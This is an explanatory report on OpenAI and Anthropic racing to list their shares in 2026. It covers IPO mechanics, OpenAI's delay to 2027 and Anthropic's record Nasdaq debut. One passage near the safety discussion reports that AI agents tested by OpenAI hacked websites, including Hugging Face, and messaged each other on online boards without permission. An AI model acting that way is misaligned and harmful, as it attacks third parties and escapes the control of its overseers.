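# The race between OpenAI and Anthropic to go public first in 2026

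## What was reported in January 2026, and how a company goes public

OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies that train general-purpose AI models and sell access to them. Both are frontier AI companies, meaning their models are among the most capable of their time. For most of 2026 both were private, so they raised money from investors they chose, and the public could not buy their shares on an exchange. In an initial public offering (IPO), a company sells shares to the general public for the first time. The shares then trade on an exchange at prices agreed between buyers and sellers.

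On 29 January 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was speeding up plans for an IPO in the last quarter of the year, and that its executives worried Anthropic would go public first. Anthropic did, listing on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, while OpenAI ruled out a listing that year. Whether the order mattered, and to whom, depends partly on what the Journal had established in January and partly on how an IPO works.

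### The two companies at the time

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022. After a restructuring in October 2025, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation remained in control with a 26% stake, and Microsoft held about 27%. According to Reuters' *OpenAI lays groundwork for juggernaut IPO at up to $1 trillion valuation* (2025), the company was then worth $500 billion, and its run-rate revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was on track to reach about $20 billion by the end of December. Those figures give OpenAI a revenue multiple (total value divided by yearly revenue) of about 25. Investors rely on this ratio when a company has no profits.

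OpenAI had no profit and did not expect any until 2030. Nolan (2026), in *A reported OpenAI IPO later this year may test investor tolerance*, compared the roughly $64 billion the company had raised with its reported commitments of $1.4 trillion for data centres by 2033. The bank HSBC projected a funding gap of $207 billion by 2030.

Anthropic was the younger and smaller of the two. Former OpenAI executives founded it, and one of them, Dario Amodei, runs it. Sales of its Claude models were climbing fast, largely because of Claude Code, a tool that writes and edits software. In December 2025 it was negotiating a private funding round at a valuation of $300 billion to $350 billion, according to a Financial Times report cited in *Anthropic hires legal heavyweights for a potential 2026 IPO* (Gülen, 2025). Anthropic too was losing billions of dollars a year, but it had told investors that it might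 break even in 2028, two years before OpenAI. Both dates were the companies' own forecasts, and companies have a reason to be optimistic in forecasts they show investors while raising money. Still, public investors comparing the two would see the smaller company forecasting profits sooner.

### The Journal's report of 29 January

The Journal's article was mainly about the timing of the IPO, for which it relied on unnamed sources. OODA Loop's *OpenAI Plans Fourth-Quarter IPO in Race to Beat Anthropic to Market* reproduces the opening, which cites "people familiar with the matter" for both the fourth-quarter plan and OpenAI's informal talks with Wall Street banks. Such talks are not binding, and a bank that takes part in them has not yet won the job of selling the shares.

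The hires were firmer evidence because anyone could check them. OpenAI had taken on Ajmere Dale as chief accounting officer and Cynthia Gaylor as corporate business finance officer, with responsibility for investor relations. A company needs both roles filled before it can publish quarterly accounts and answer to thousands of shareholders. But OpenAI would need them just as much for a listing in 2027, so while the hires support the claim that it was preparing, they are little evidence of when it meant to list.

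DigitalToday, a Korean outlet, reported that OpenAI's executives were privately worried about Anthropic, citing people familiar with sentiment inside the company. No executive said so on the record, and readers could not tell how many executives shared the worry, how strongly they felt it, or what the sources stood to gain by passing it on.

PYMNTS's *OpenAI Preps Fourth-Quarter IPO and Builds Out Finance Team* says the Journal reported that Anthropic had told financial partners it was open to listing by the end of the year. Some outlets retold this as a plan to list, which is a much stronger claim. The remark was also made in a private conversation, and the newspaper learned of it second-hand. Anthropic had been adding finance staff as well. The Decoder's *OpenAI planning IPO for late 2026, fears Anthropic might go public first* names Andrew Zloto and Kevin Chang, a former investor at the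 private equity firm Blackstone. Munene's *OpenAI Hires Finance Leaders Ahead of Q4 2026 IPO* reports that Zloto was to lead capital markets, the work of raising money from investors, and that Anthropic had not announced Chang's hire.

The Journal also expected the company that listed first to have a better chance of attracting a large number of stock market investors, including private individuals who wanted a stake in generative AI and had few ways to buy one. This is the only point in the article that directly addresses why being first should matter. The summaries give no source for it, named or unnamed. It seems to be the reporters' own judgement, or perhaps a common opinion among the bankers they spoke to.

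The same article gave reasons to doubt the date. OpenAI was in the middle of a private funding round of more than $100 billion, at a valuation of up to $830 billion, and the round could take most of the year. SoftBank was discussing investing about $30 billion and Amazon up to $50 billion. Google was putting pressure on OpenAI's main consumer business, and a lawsuit by Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, was going to trial with up to $134 billion in damages at stake. The funding round would also raise the valuation the IPO had to match. If OpenAI sold private shares at an $830 billion valuation and then went public at a lower one, the IPO would be a "down round", meaning a share sale at a lower valuation than the previous one, and the most recent investors would start with a loss.

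### Did Anthropic's plans cause OpenAI's hurry?

The Journal implied, but did not state, that OpenAI was speeding up its plans because of Anthropic. Its opening describes OpenAI as "accelerating its plans as competition with rival Anthropic intensifies", which connects the two developments in time but not as cause and effect. The headline goes further, describing a race to beat Anthropic to market. On 30 January, Nolan wrote that OpenAI "may" be considering an IPO that year "in part" to get ahead of Anthropic. On 2 February, in a shorter item for Oreskovic's newsletter *Start your engines* (2026), Nolan credited the Journal with the news that OpenAI had begun talking to banks "in an effort to beat" its rival. The second item dropped the hedges without citing new evidence.

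The executives' worry is evidence of a motive, but it does not show that the worry moved the date, and the Journal also reported other explanations. One, relayed by PYMNTS, was that a general reopening of the IPO market was shaping the timing. That market had been thin. Munene cites figures from the research firm Renaissance Capital showing that about 202 US companies raised $44 billion through IPOs in 2025, compared with 397 companies and more than $142 billion in 2021. A company hoping to sell shares on OpenAI's scale would want to do so in a good year. Oninvest's *Developer ChatGPT is rushing to IPO in 2026 ahead of Antrophic* repeats another of the Journal's points, that an IPO could restore confidence among investors who had begun to ask how OpenAI would pay for its chips and data centres.

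OpenAI was also considering a listing before the talk of a race began. On 30 October 2025 Reuters reported, citing three people familiar with the matter, that the company was preparing for an IPO at a valuation of up to $1 trillion. It had considered raising $60 billion or more, which would have exceeded the total raised by all US IPOs that year, and might file with regulators as early as the second half of 2026. Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, had told associates that the company was aiming for a listing in 2027, but some advisers expected one in late 2026. A spokesperson said that an IPO was "not our focus", but Sam Altman, the chief executive, had said in a livestream that week that it was "the most likely path for us, given the capital needs that we'll have".

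Reports about Anthropic followed in early December, when the Financial Times, citing two people with knowledge of the decision, said the company had hired the law firm Wilson Sonsini to start work on an IPO that could come in 2026. OODA Loop's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races OpenAI to go public* adds that several other people described its talks with large investment banks as preliminary and informal. The two companies were therefore already being described as racing eight weeks before the Journal's article, with Anthropic said to be chasing OpenAI. *Anthropic plows toward an IPO* (Nusca, 2025) quotes Anthropic as saying it had not decided "when or even whether" to list. Its finance chief, Krishna Rao, whom it hired in 2024, came from the home-rental company Airbnb, where he had helped raise more than $10 billion, including the money from Airbnb's own IPO (Fortune, 2026).

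Altman said more about going public on the *Big Technology Podcast* on 18 December. *Sam Altman says he's '0%' excited to be CEO* (Rogelberg, 2025) quotes him as saying, "Am I excited to be a public company CEO? 0%." He was partly excited for OpenAI to be a public company and partly expected it to be "really annoying". He would not say whether it would happen in 2026. His reasons for listing were that OpenAI needed a great deal of capital and would at some point "cross all of the shareholder limits"; neither concerned Anthropic. The limits come from a US rule that requires a private company with too many registered shareholders to publish accounts much as a listed one does, which removes one of the main advantages of staying private.

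Between October and January, OpenAI seems to have started planning for the earlier of two dates that people around it had been discussing. The news about Anthropic's lawyers came in the same period, which fits the idea that its rival's progress added pressure. But the $100 billion funding round also opened in that period, and the IPO market picked up. The need for money explains why OpenAI would list, and Anthropic is one plausible reason among several for doing so sooner.

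### How an IPO works, and where a company can still change its mind

An IPO is mostly private until its last few weeks, so outsiders can't easily tell which company is ahead. A company can also stop or slow down at nearly every stage.

The work starts with lawyers, accountants and banks. DigitalToday describes choosing law firms as one of the first concrete steps, usually followed by choosing banks. Anthropic had Wilson Sonsini, and The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI had picked Cooley and Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz. The banks that manage and sell an IPO are its underwriters. In the common arrangement, which Fidelity's *IPO Glossary* lists as a firm commitment, they buy the shares outright from the company and resell them to investors. They usually earn a percentage of the offering price. A company can still drop the plan easily at this stage. Speeding up is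 harder, because a large company needs three years of audited accounts in good order, which a new chief accounting officer can help prepare, before it can file anything useful.

US law forbids a company to sell shares to the public unless it registers the sale with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator, or qualifies for an exemption. The usual registration form is the S-1, which describes the company's business, finances, risks, lawsuits and intended use of the money. Before filing publicly, a company can send the SEC a confidential draft, which commits it to nothing and which it can withdraw. Congress first allowed this for "emerging growth companies", whose yearly revenue must now be below $1.235 billion. OpenAI's revenue was far above that limit, but the SEC's *Draft Registration Statement Processing Procedures Expanded* (2017) allows companies of any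 size to submit drafts.

The SEC loosened the process again in March 2025. A company may now leave the names of its underwriters out of its first draft, so it can start the review before it has chosen its banks. White & Case's *SEC expands accommodations for issuers submitting draft registration statements* recommends the change to companies that "want to get the review clock started". The change made it easier for OpenAI and Anthropic to submit a draft early.

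A confidential draft filing gives a company the option to go public without committing it to do so. OpenAI and Anthropic both submitted one in mid-2026. OpenAI said the filing "gives us the option to go public sooner if that ends up ...", but that it might wait a good while. Anthropic said its proposed IPO would depend on market conditions "and other factors". Morningstar's *OpenAI joins the mega-AI lab IPO race, but timing is uncertain* reports both statements. Neither company had to announce its filing, and OpenAI said it did so because it expected the news to leak. The order in which companies file their drafts is therefore a poor guide to the order in which they will list.

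The SEC's staff then review the draft for missing, unclear or inconsistent disclosure and send comments. The company revises and resubmits, often several times over weeks or months. The staff do not judge whether the shares are a good investment. The company has some control over the pace because it can choose how quickly to respond, and the SEC considers reasonable requests to speed up a review. The company can also finish or nearly finish the review and then wait for a better moment to go public, updating its figures as they go out of date.

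A company that has submitted drafts of its S-1 confidentially must publish them, along with the S-1 itself, at least 15 days before the road show, when executives and underwriters present the company to large investors. Its competitor therefore has at least 15 days plus the length of the road show to respond. That is far too little time to catch up if the competitor has no draft under review, but if the SEC has already reviewed its draft, it can publish within days and list at almost the same time. A company can still postpone or withdraw after publication, but investors will have seen its accounts and will wonder why it stopped.

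During the road show, the underwriters collect orders. The SEC's *Updated Investor Bulletin* describes the "order book" as a list of how many shares each client would like and at what price. These orders are indications of interest, which investors may still change. The underwriters combine the book with their own estimate of the company's worth, which they base partly on comparables, similar companies whose shares already trade publicly. OpenAI and Anthropic had poor comparables. Investors could find very few pure plays in AI, meaning shares whose value depends almost entirely on one business. Nolan counted the chipmaker Nvidia and cloud providers such as CoreWeave, but building and selling AI models is not the main business of any of them. Alphabet and Microsoft combine AI with advertising, cloud computing and software. Whichever of the two companies listed first would become the comparable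 for the other.

Once the staff have no more comments, the SEC declares the registration effective, normally at a time the company has requested. The underwriters recommend a share price, and the company decides. If orders are weak, the company can still cut the price, sell fewer shares or call off the sale, but once it signs the underwriting agreement at a fixed price, it has in practice sold its shares.

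The company and its underwriters want somewhat different prices. A higher price brings the company more money and the underwriters a larger fee, but the underwriters also have to please the clients who buy the shares. As a result, shares are often underpriced, meaning that they start trading above the offer price. Suppose a company sells 100 million shares at $50 each and trading opens at $65. The company has raised $5 billion for shares that the market values at $6.5 billion, and the $1.5 billion difference goes to the investors who bought shares in the offering.

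Those investors are mostly institutions and wealthy clients of the banks. Ordinary individuals more often buy in the following days from existing shareholders, so their money goes to those sellers, not to the company. This limits the benefit the Journal expected for the first company to list. Unless a company reserves shares for individuals in the offering, their enthusiasm helps it indirectly, by raising the price of shares it can later sell, use to pay staff or use to buy other companies.

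First-day prices can also mislead, because so few shares change hands. A company's float is the part of its shares that the public can trade. If OpenAI had raised $60 billion at a valuation of $1 trillion, as it was considering in October 2025, the new shares would have made up only 6% of the company. When many buyers compete for a small float, the price can rise steeply for reasons that have little to do with the business. Underwriters may also buy shares in the first days to keep the price from falling, and it can drop once they stop. Index funds hold the shares in a published index, in the same proportions, so they must buy a new company's shares once the index adds them, whatever their managers think of the price.

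Most of the remaining shares belong to founders, staff and early investors, who usually cannot sell some or all of their shares during a lock-up period after the IPO, typically 180 days. The SEC does not require lock-ups; they come from agreements with the underwriters or from the company itself. SoFi notes that some companies stagger them, so that shares become available for sale on different dates. The share price often falls as those dates approach, because investors can see in the S-1 how many shares are about to become available. If a company listed in November with a 180-day lock-up, its largest group of potential sellers would be free to sell the following May.

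## Why OpenAI waited and Anthropic listed first

OpenAI's executives reportedly worried in January that Anthropic would list before them. In mid-June, people following the two companies still expected OpenAI to go public in September and Anthropic about a month later, according to *OpenAI*, an analyst's note for the research firm PitchBook (Rolfes, 2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI was leaning towards listing in 2027. It chose to wait knowing that Anthropic would probably list in the meantime, so its reasons for waiting are also evidence of how much it valued being first.

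### Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in the private market

OpenAI closed its funding round sooner than the Journal had expected in January. It first announced $110 billion from backers including SoftBank, Amazon and Nvidia, at a valuation of $840 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI files for US IPO after Anthropic* (2026). In March the total reached $122 billion and the valuation $852 billion.

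Both valuations include the new money. SoftBank's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* gives OpenAI's value before the investment as $730 billion, and some news reports use that lower figure for the same round. OpenAI later aimed for a $1 trillion valuation in its IPO, which was 37% above $730 billion but only 17% above $852 billion. The newest investors would profit only if the IPO valued OpenAI at more than $852 billion.

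SoftBank agreed to pay $30 billion of the money after March, in three equal parts in April, July and October. This would bring its total investment in OpenAI to about $65 billion, including the $34.6 billion it had invested since September 2024. Traders in Tokyo came to treat SoftBank's shares as an indirect bet on an OpenAI listing.

Anthropic's valuation rose much faster than OpenAI's. It was $183 billion when Fortune profiled the company in December 2025. On 28 May 2026, Anthropic announced a $65 billion funding round at a valuation of $965 billion, more than five times as much. Altimeter Capital, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia Capital led the round. In *Anthropic confidentially files its S-1 first*, Garfinkle (2026) describes "relentless demand" for Anthropic and reports hearing that investors buying existing shares from staff and early backers were less keen on OpenAI's.

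The main reason was Anthropic's higher revenue. Its run-rate revenue reached $47 billion in May, while Rolfes put OpenAI's at roughly $25 billion. Part of that gap exists because Anthropic reports its sales gross, while OpenAI subtracts what partners receive. Rolfes cuts Anthropic's figure by 30% to make the two comparable, which still leaves about $33 billion. Private investors had therefore valued Anthropic more highly than OpenAI before either company announced a filing.

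### Two draft filings and SpaceX's debut

Anthropic was also the first to announce a confidential draft. On 1 June, Anthropic (2026) said it had submitted the draft S-1 that day and now had "the option to go public after the SEC completes its review". It had not yet set a price or a number of shares. OpenAI announced its draft a week later, on 8 June. OpenAI's *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026) describes the submission only as recent, so OpenAI's draft may have reached the SEC first. Most traders on prediction markets had expected OpenAI to file before Anthropic.

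OpenAI was more hesitant than Anthropic about timing. Anthropic's only condition was the usual one about markets. OpenAI said it might wait because some of the things it wanted to do were "likely easier as a private company", but it did not name them.

At about the same time, Altman told staff that he expected OpenAI to list within a year, but that a faster "takeoff" in recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build better AI, could make a delay worthwhile. He wrote that the technology and the world might change in surprising ways, and that "there might be good reasons to be a private company during that time". The Information obtained the internal message, which PYMNTS's *OpenAI CEO Tells Staff to Expect IPO 'Within the Next Year'* (2026) summarises.

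OpenAI's preparations suggested an earlier date. Reuters had reported that the company was aiming for a valuation of up to $1 trillion and might list as early as September. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley were leading the preparations. In May a jury had unanimously rejected Musk's lawsuit, which removed one obstacle to listing.

Both companies could then gauge investors' appetite from the IPO of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which had merged with his AI company, xAI, in February. On 11 June, SpaceX priced its shares at $135 each, valuing the company at about $1.75 trillion and raising $75 billion, the most any company had ever raised in an IPO. Later reports put the total at $85 billion or $86 billion, which is consistent with underwriters using their usual option to buy up to 15% more shares at the offer price.

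SpaceX's shares rose to $225.64 within three trading days, then fell almost 35% to $147.11 on 23 June. Investors who got shares in the offering were still ahead, since the shares stayed above the $135 offering price during those weeks. Those who bought at the peak, many of them probably individuals who could not get shares in the offering, had lost a third of their money in about a week.

### OpenAI leans towards 2027

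On 25 June, two days after that low, the New York Times reported that OpenAI was leaning towards delaying its IPO until 2027, citing three people involved in the discussions. According to The Decoder's *Altman won't go public for less than $1 trillion* (2026), advisers had offered Altman a choice between listing in 2027 at a valuation of $1 trillion and listing sooner for less. He called anything below $1 trillion a "nonstarter". The advisers pointed to SpaceX's falling shares and volatile technology markets, and warned that individual investors were unlikely to show much enthusiasm.

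Bloomberg reported the next day that a 2027 date could put OpenAI's listing after Anthropic's. These plans may not have been firm. Dina (2026), citing CNBC in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*, reports that OpenAI had not yet held the early investor meetings that usually precede an IPO.

SoftBank's shares fell by as much as 13% that day, and shares in Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley also slipped. The delay hurt SoftBank because it had been trying to borrow at least $6 billion against its OpenAI stake, and lenders had balked, partly because they could not easily price shares that did not trade. Quartz (2026) reports that SoftBank also had to repay a $40 billion loan in March 2027, which it had taken out to fund its OpenAI investments. A 2026 listing would have given its lenders a market price before then. OpenAI's backers and bankers therefore had more immediate reasons than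 OpenAI itself to want a quick IPO.

Altman and his finance chief, Friar, had apparently disagreed about the listing date for months. According to Rolfes, Friar had favoured 2027 since October 2025 and by spring was arguing that OpenAI needed more time because of its spending commitments and the work of public reporting, while Altman wanted to list in September 2026. Rolfes concludes that Friar won the argument because of SpaceX's share price.

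In August Friar told staff that OpenAI "will be a public company in 2027", or sooner if the business kept growing fast. CNBC got the remarks from two people familiar with them, and *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (Dina, 2026) relays them. She described an IPO as "another fundraise", said the $122 billion raised in March gave OpenAI flexibility, and told staff not to worry if Anthropic listed first: "We are running our own race." Anthropic had just reported a small operating profit and, for the first time, higher quarterly revenue than OpenAI, so she had an obvious reason to reassure them. Still, her message was almost the opposite of the worry the Journal had described in January.

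Altman ruled out taking OpenAI public in 2026 in an interview with Fortune on 11 September. Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, quotes him: "given everything happening with safety, right now would be an ill-advised moment". Asked directly about the year, he answered, "I would say not 2026." He said OpenAI first had to work out what safety would require and how the industry and governments could cooperate.

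Earlier that week, on 8 September, a researcher named Jacob Coxon had publicly resigned from Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI, where he had also worked, of developing AI irresponsibly. Over the summer, groups of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) had hacked websites and exchanged messages on online boards without permission. One target was Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August the independent evaluator METR found that OpenAI had been testing the agents behind that attack. Altman told his staff that OpenAI was considering slowing its most advanced work.

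The day after Altman's interview, Amodei announced that Anthropic would permanently give outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees. In a blog post that Ma quotes, he also argued that AI developers had to increase their models' capabilities more slowly. Berkowitz and Phifer (2026) wrote in *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says* that Altman's decision put "the ball squarely" in Amodei's court. It was reasonable to ask why an IPO was wise for Anthropic if safety concerns made one unwise for OpenAI.

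### Anthropic's IPO

Anthropic went ahead on 26 October, publishing its S-1 and saying it would list on the Nasdaq under the symbol ANT. Newsday's *AI companies are barreling toward huge Wall Street debuts* (2026) mentions reports that Anthropic's value could rise to $1.5 trillion or even $2 trillion. OpenAI still had a short time to respond by publishing its own S-1, but it did not try. On 4 November its president, Greg Brockman, told a Wall Street Journal conference that OpenAI expected to be ready for an IPO in 2027 (Kitson, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*, 2026).

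Anthropic had planned to charge between $70 and $78 a share, but strong demand let it set the price at $83 on 18 November. That gave it a fully diluted valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to an Axios report cited in Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). A fully diluted valuation includes shares that have not been issued yet but that staff and others have a right to receive. Investors usually price private rounds on the same basis, so the figure can be compared with Anthropic's $965 billion valuation in May. It is about 55% higher, after less than six months.

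Anthropic sold shares in a public offering and, at the same price of $83, privately to seven companies: AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC. All seven make chips or run data centres, so Anthropic was raising money from the industries that its spending supports. It announced the final figures on 20 November, after the underwriters had used their option to buy 147 million extra shares (Anthropic, 2026). The amounts below are before fees and differ slightly from the total because of rounding.

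| Part of the sale | Shares (millions) | Proceeds at $83 |
|---|---|---|
| Sold to the public by Anthropic | 1,103.4 | $91.6 billion |
| Sold to the public by existing shareholders | 23.6 | $2.0 billion |
| Sold privately by Anthropic to seven companies | 313.3 | $26.0 billion |
| Total | 1,440.3 | $119.5 billion |

News reports on the day of the debut gave a lower figure of $81.3 billion, which leaves out the extra shares and the private sale. Anthropic broke SpaceX's record with or without the extra shares. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) compares the $81.3 billion with SpaceX's $75 billion. With the extra shares, Anthropic's total was $93.5 billion and SpaceX's was about $86 billion.

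Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the shares in its offering for small investors, according to *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026). Those shares were worth up to $16 billion at the offer price, not counting the underwriters' extra shares. The Journal had expected whichever company listed first to attract individual investors, and the reserved shares let Anthropic raise money from them directly.

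Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November at $111.50, 34% above the offer price, as Euronews reported in *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026). That price gave the company a fully diluted valuation of about $2 trillion. The shares closed at just over $97, still 17% above the offer. Investors in the public offering therefore had a combined paper profit of almost $16 billion, which was the IPO's first-day underpricing. The main US share indexes fell to seven-month lows the same day because of worries about AI, according to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026).

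The gain lasted three trading days. On 24 November the shares fell as low as $75.61 and closed at $81.91, below the offer price for the first time. *Anthropic Shares Sink Below $83 IPO Price* (Faisal, 2026) cites Dow Jones data showing that Anthropic's market value briefly dropped to $999.5 billion. That figure counts only existing shares, so it isn't comparable to the $1.5 trillion figure. It implies about 13.2 billion existing shares, which were worth about $1.1 trillion at the offer price. The float was small, as the public offering made up only about 8.5% of existing shares.

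Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026) found no clear cause for the fall, but quoted the analyst Dan Ives, who thought investors were moving money into other companies. Another analyst, quoted by Dina (2026) in *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*, called the fall "the real price discovery", meaning that investors were only now finding out what the shares were worth. The banks Canaccord and Oppenheimer and the broker Wedbush remained positive.

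The shares then recovered, rising 11% on 4 December to close at $91.88, almost 11% above the $83 offer price, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading* (2026). They must have closed at about $82.79 the day before, so investors who had bought at the offer price went from a small loss to a healthy gain in one day. Two weeks of such unsteady prices are too little to judge whether Anthropic sold its shares for too little or too much. The money it raised is more solid evidence, because later falls in the share price do not reduce it.

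### Which reasons for OpenAI's wait hold up

The explanation with the most direct evidence is that Altman insisted on a $1 trillion valuation, though all of that evidence comes from unnamed people. Three of them, who were in the discussions, told the Times about a specific choice Altman reportedly faced and a word he reportedly used. Rolfes goes further, arguing that a company that believed investors would pay $1 trillion would have sold shares, so OpenAI's management revealed by waiting that it expected less. He calls the choice the closest OpenAI had come to a live "book-build", the collecting of investors' orders.

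OpenAI's advisers may well have been wrong about demand. OpenAI had held no early meetings with investors, so it had no orders to check the advisers' opinion against. Less than five months later, in a falling market, investors bought Anthropic shares at a fully diluted valuation of $1.5 trillion. Anthropic had better financial results to show them, which limits the comparison, but its IPO shows that the market could absorb a trillion-dollar AI company in 2026.

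The fall in SpaceX's share price is a weaker explanation on its own, though the timing fits and OpenAI's advisers reportedly raised it. On 25 June the shares closed near $153, still 13% above the offer price, so investors who had bought at the IPO were still ahead. The fall was a warning about how shares can trade in the weeks after an IPO, but Anthropic saw it too, kept preparing, and listed. It could have lowered the price that OpenAI's advisers thought achievable, but this mattered only because Altman would not accept a lower one.

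OpenAI's losses would have made a high price harder to defend. It lost $38.5 billion in 2025 on revenue of $13.07 billion, according to Quartz (2026). Its operating loss, which leaves out financial items unrelated to running the business, was about $21 billion, and it used about $8 billion in cash. Rolfes thinks timing was the main problem. If OpenAI had published an S-1 in the autumn of 2026, investors would have seen those 2025 results just as Anthropic was reporting its first operating profit, roughly $559 million in the second quarter. By waiting until 2027, OpenAI could lead with its 2026 results. It could also delay disclosing the exact terms of its spending on data centres and chips, which it had cut from about $1.4 trillion in commitments to about $600 billion by 2030.

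This part of the argument is Rolfes's inference, and no one at OpenAI is on record as making it. But it agrees with what Friar reportedly told colleagues about spending and reporting, and she held that view long before SpaceX listed. Anthropic's listing complicates the argument, because investors bought the shares even though the prospectus showed a loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, most of it an accounting charge. They seem to have been willing to accept a huge headline loss when the underlying business was growing fast and close to profit. In 2026 OpenAI could claim to be growing fast but could hardly claim to be close to profit.

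These reasons would have mattered little if OpenAI had been short of money, but the March round had removed that pressure, as Friar told staff. Rolfes adds that OpenAI planned to let employees sell some of their shares privately at the $852 billion valuation, which addressed another common reason for listing. He expected the company to use about $27 billion in cash in 2026 and $63 billion in 2027, so it could afford to wait a year but perhaps not several. In January, Altman's main argument for going public had been that OpenAI needed capital. That was still his main argument, but the need no longer determined when OpenAI had to list.

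Safety is the only reason for waiting that Altman gave publicly under his own name, and it predates the events of September. In June, OpenAI had said that some things would be easier as a private company, and at about the same time Altman had told staff that fast progress might justify a delay. He connected the two in the Fortune interview, saying that OpenAI needed to be free to make decisions that were "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders". A pause in training, which he had discussed, would be one such decision.

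The dates suggest that safety fears were not the original reason for OpenAI's delay. OpenAI was leaning towards a 2027 listing in June, before the Hugging Face attack, and Friar told staff in August, before Coxon resigned, to expect one in 2027. The same fears did not stop Anthropic, whose chief executive was calling for slower progress six weeks before he published an S-1. Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, accepts that the safety fears are valid but wonders whether it is "easier to talk about apocalyptic fears of the future than concerns of the present". She points out that investors had put more than $180 billion into OpenAI and were still waiting for a way to sell.

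Altman's words can also be read more charitably, to mean that safety concerns made a probable delay certain. OpenAI's own agents had carried out the attack, so after the summer the company would have had to describe the incident and its legal risks to investors while still finding out what had gone wrong. That may have settled the matter. In August Friar still allowed for a listing before 2027, but nobody at OpenAI did after the interview.

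OpenAI most likely delayed its IPO because Altman wanted a price that its accounts could not yet justify. Advisers were also nervous about SpaceX's shares, and OpenAI had enough cash to wait. Safety concerns then ruled out an IPO for the rest of 2026. Anthropic does not seem to have hurried. Summer reports put its listing in September or October, but it listed in late November, with no sign that another company was about to list first.

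Despite the worry the Journal reported in January, Altman reportedly refused even to consider accepting a lower valuation, which by late June would have let OpenAI try to list before Anthropic. He valued being first at less than the gap between $1 trillion and the price his advisers had in mind. He also sounded untroubled in the week of Anthropic's debut, when he told the news site Semafor that demand for AI shares far exceeded supply. If true, that would leave plenty of buyers for the company that listed second.

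### What Anthropic was first at

Other AI companies were on the stock market before Anthropic, and at least one of them had listed earlier in 2026. Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft had traded for years, and Alphabet's Gemini models competed directly with Claude and ChatGPT. Several Chinese model developers had already listed in Hong Kong. SpaceX had owned xAI, the developer of the Grok models, since February, so anyone who bought SpaceX shares in June was also investing in xAI.

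But xAI was a small part of that purchase. Rolfes values it at $250 billion within SpaceX, about a seventh of SpaceX's value at its IPO, and the rest depended largely on rockets and satellites. Shares in Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft offer even less direct exposure to AI, because they rise and fall with advertising and software. The Chinese developers were much closer to pure plays, but they were far smaller, traded on a different exchange under different rules, and generally trailed the best American models.

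Anthropic was the first American pure play among the frontier AI companies to list, and it beat OpenAI in what the Journal had described as a race. Before 19 November, investors could not buy shares on a US exchange in a company that depended almost entirely on selling leading AI models. OpenAI had been the better-known candidate to offer such shares, but it left that role to Anthropic for at least several months.

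## How the first company to list could take investors' money ahead of the second

The best-known argument for listing first is that demand for AI shares is limited. Many investors wanted shares in a company focused on AI models, and before Anthropic's debut no frontier AI company of that kind was listed on a US exchange. Investors also limit how much of their money they put into any one industry. If those limits are tight, the first company to list meets all the built-up demand and takes most of the money set aside for the industry, so the second has to sell to investors who already own what they wanted.

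The argument holds only if investors want this kind of share in particular and have no good substitute for it, their limits are firm, and they are unwilling to swap the first company's shares for the second's.

### Who made the argument, and who dismissed it

The Journal made the argument briefly in a January report, and Nolan explained the reasoning a day later. Anthropic's earlier break-even date could make its shares more attractive than OpenAI's. But if OpenAI listed first, it might "capture the lion's share of pent-up demand" for pure plays, especially among individuals. Going first would then be worth more to the weaker company, because it could sell its shares before investors had a better alternative.

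Morningstar reports that Kyle Stanford, an analyst at PitchBook, thinks SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic could either open the way for other IPOs or take so much money that they shut other companies out. The outcome may depend on whether the giant listings draw new money into the market or use up a fixed amount.

OpenAI's leaders played down the importance of listing first. Friar told staff in August not to worry if Anthropic listed first, and Altman said in November that demand for AI shares far exceeded supply. If he was right, the second company would lose nothing by waiting. But both worked for the company that was about to list second, and neither is reported to have given figures.

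Some commentators thought Anthropic's listing had hurt OpenAI. Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, asks why any investor would choose OpenAI's shares over Anthropic's without a heavy discount. He cites the companies' accounts for the third quarter of 2026, when Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion against OpenAI's $10 billion, and OpenAI's operating loss was 24 times Anthropic's. His argument is mostly about which company is stronger and only partly about which listed first, because investors would have had the same reasons to prefer Anthropic if OpenAI had listed a month earlier, although they would have had to wait to act on them.

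### How firm are investors' limits?

Under US law, a mutual fund that calls itself diversified may put no more than 5% of its assets into any one company, though the rule covers only three-quarters of its portfolio. Most funds also commit to putting no more than 25% into a single industry. The 5% rule doesn't help the first company to list, because it applies to Anthropic and OpenAI separately. The two would share the industry limit, but if a fund classes AI developers as software companies, its holdings in Microsoft and others already count towards that limit.

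The limits that fund managers set themselves probably matter more. Suppose a manager with a $10 billion fund is willing to hold 3% of it, or $300 million, in companies that develop AI models. Anthropic lists first, and the manager spends the full $300 million on its shares. When OpenAI lists, the manager can pass on the offering, raise the limit, or sell $150 million of Anthropic shares to buy OpenAI. If the manager swaps, OpenAI raises as much from this fund as it would have if both companies had listed on the same day. Anthropic keeps the money it raised, but the selling puts downward pressure on its share price.

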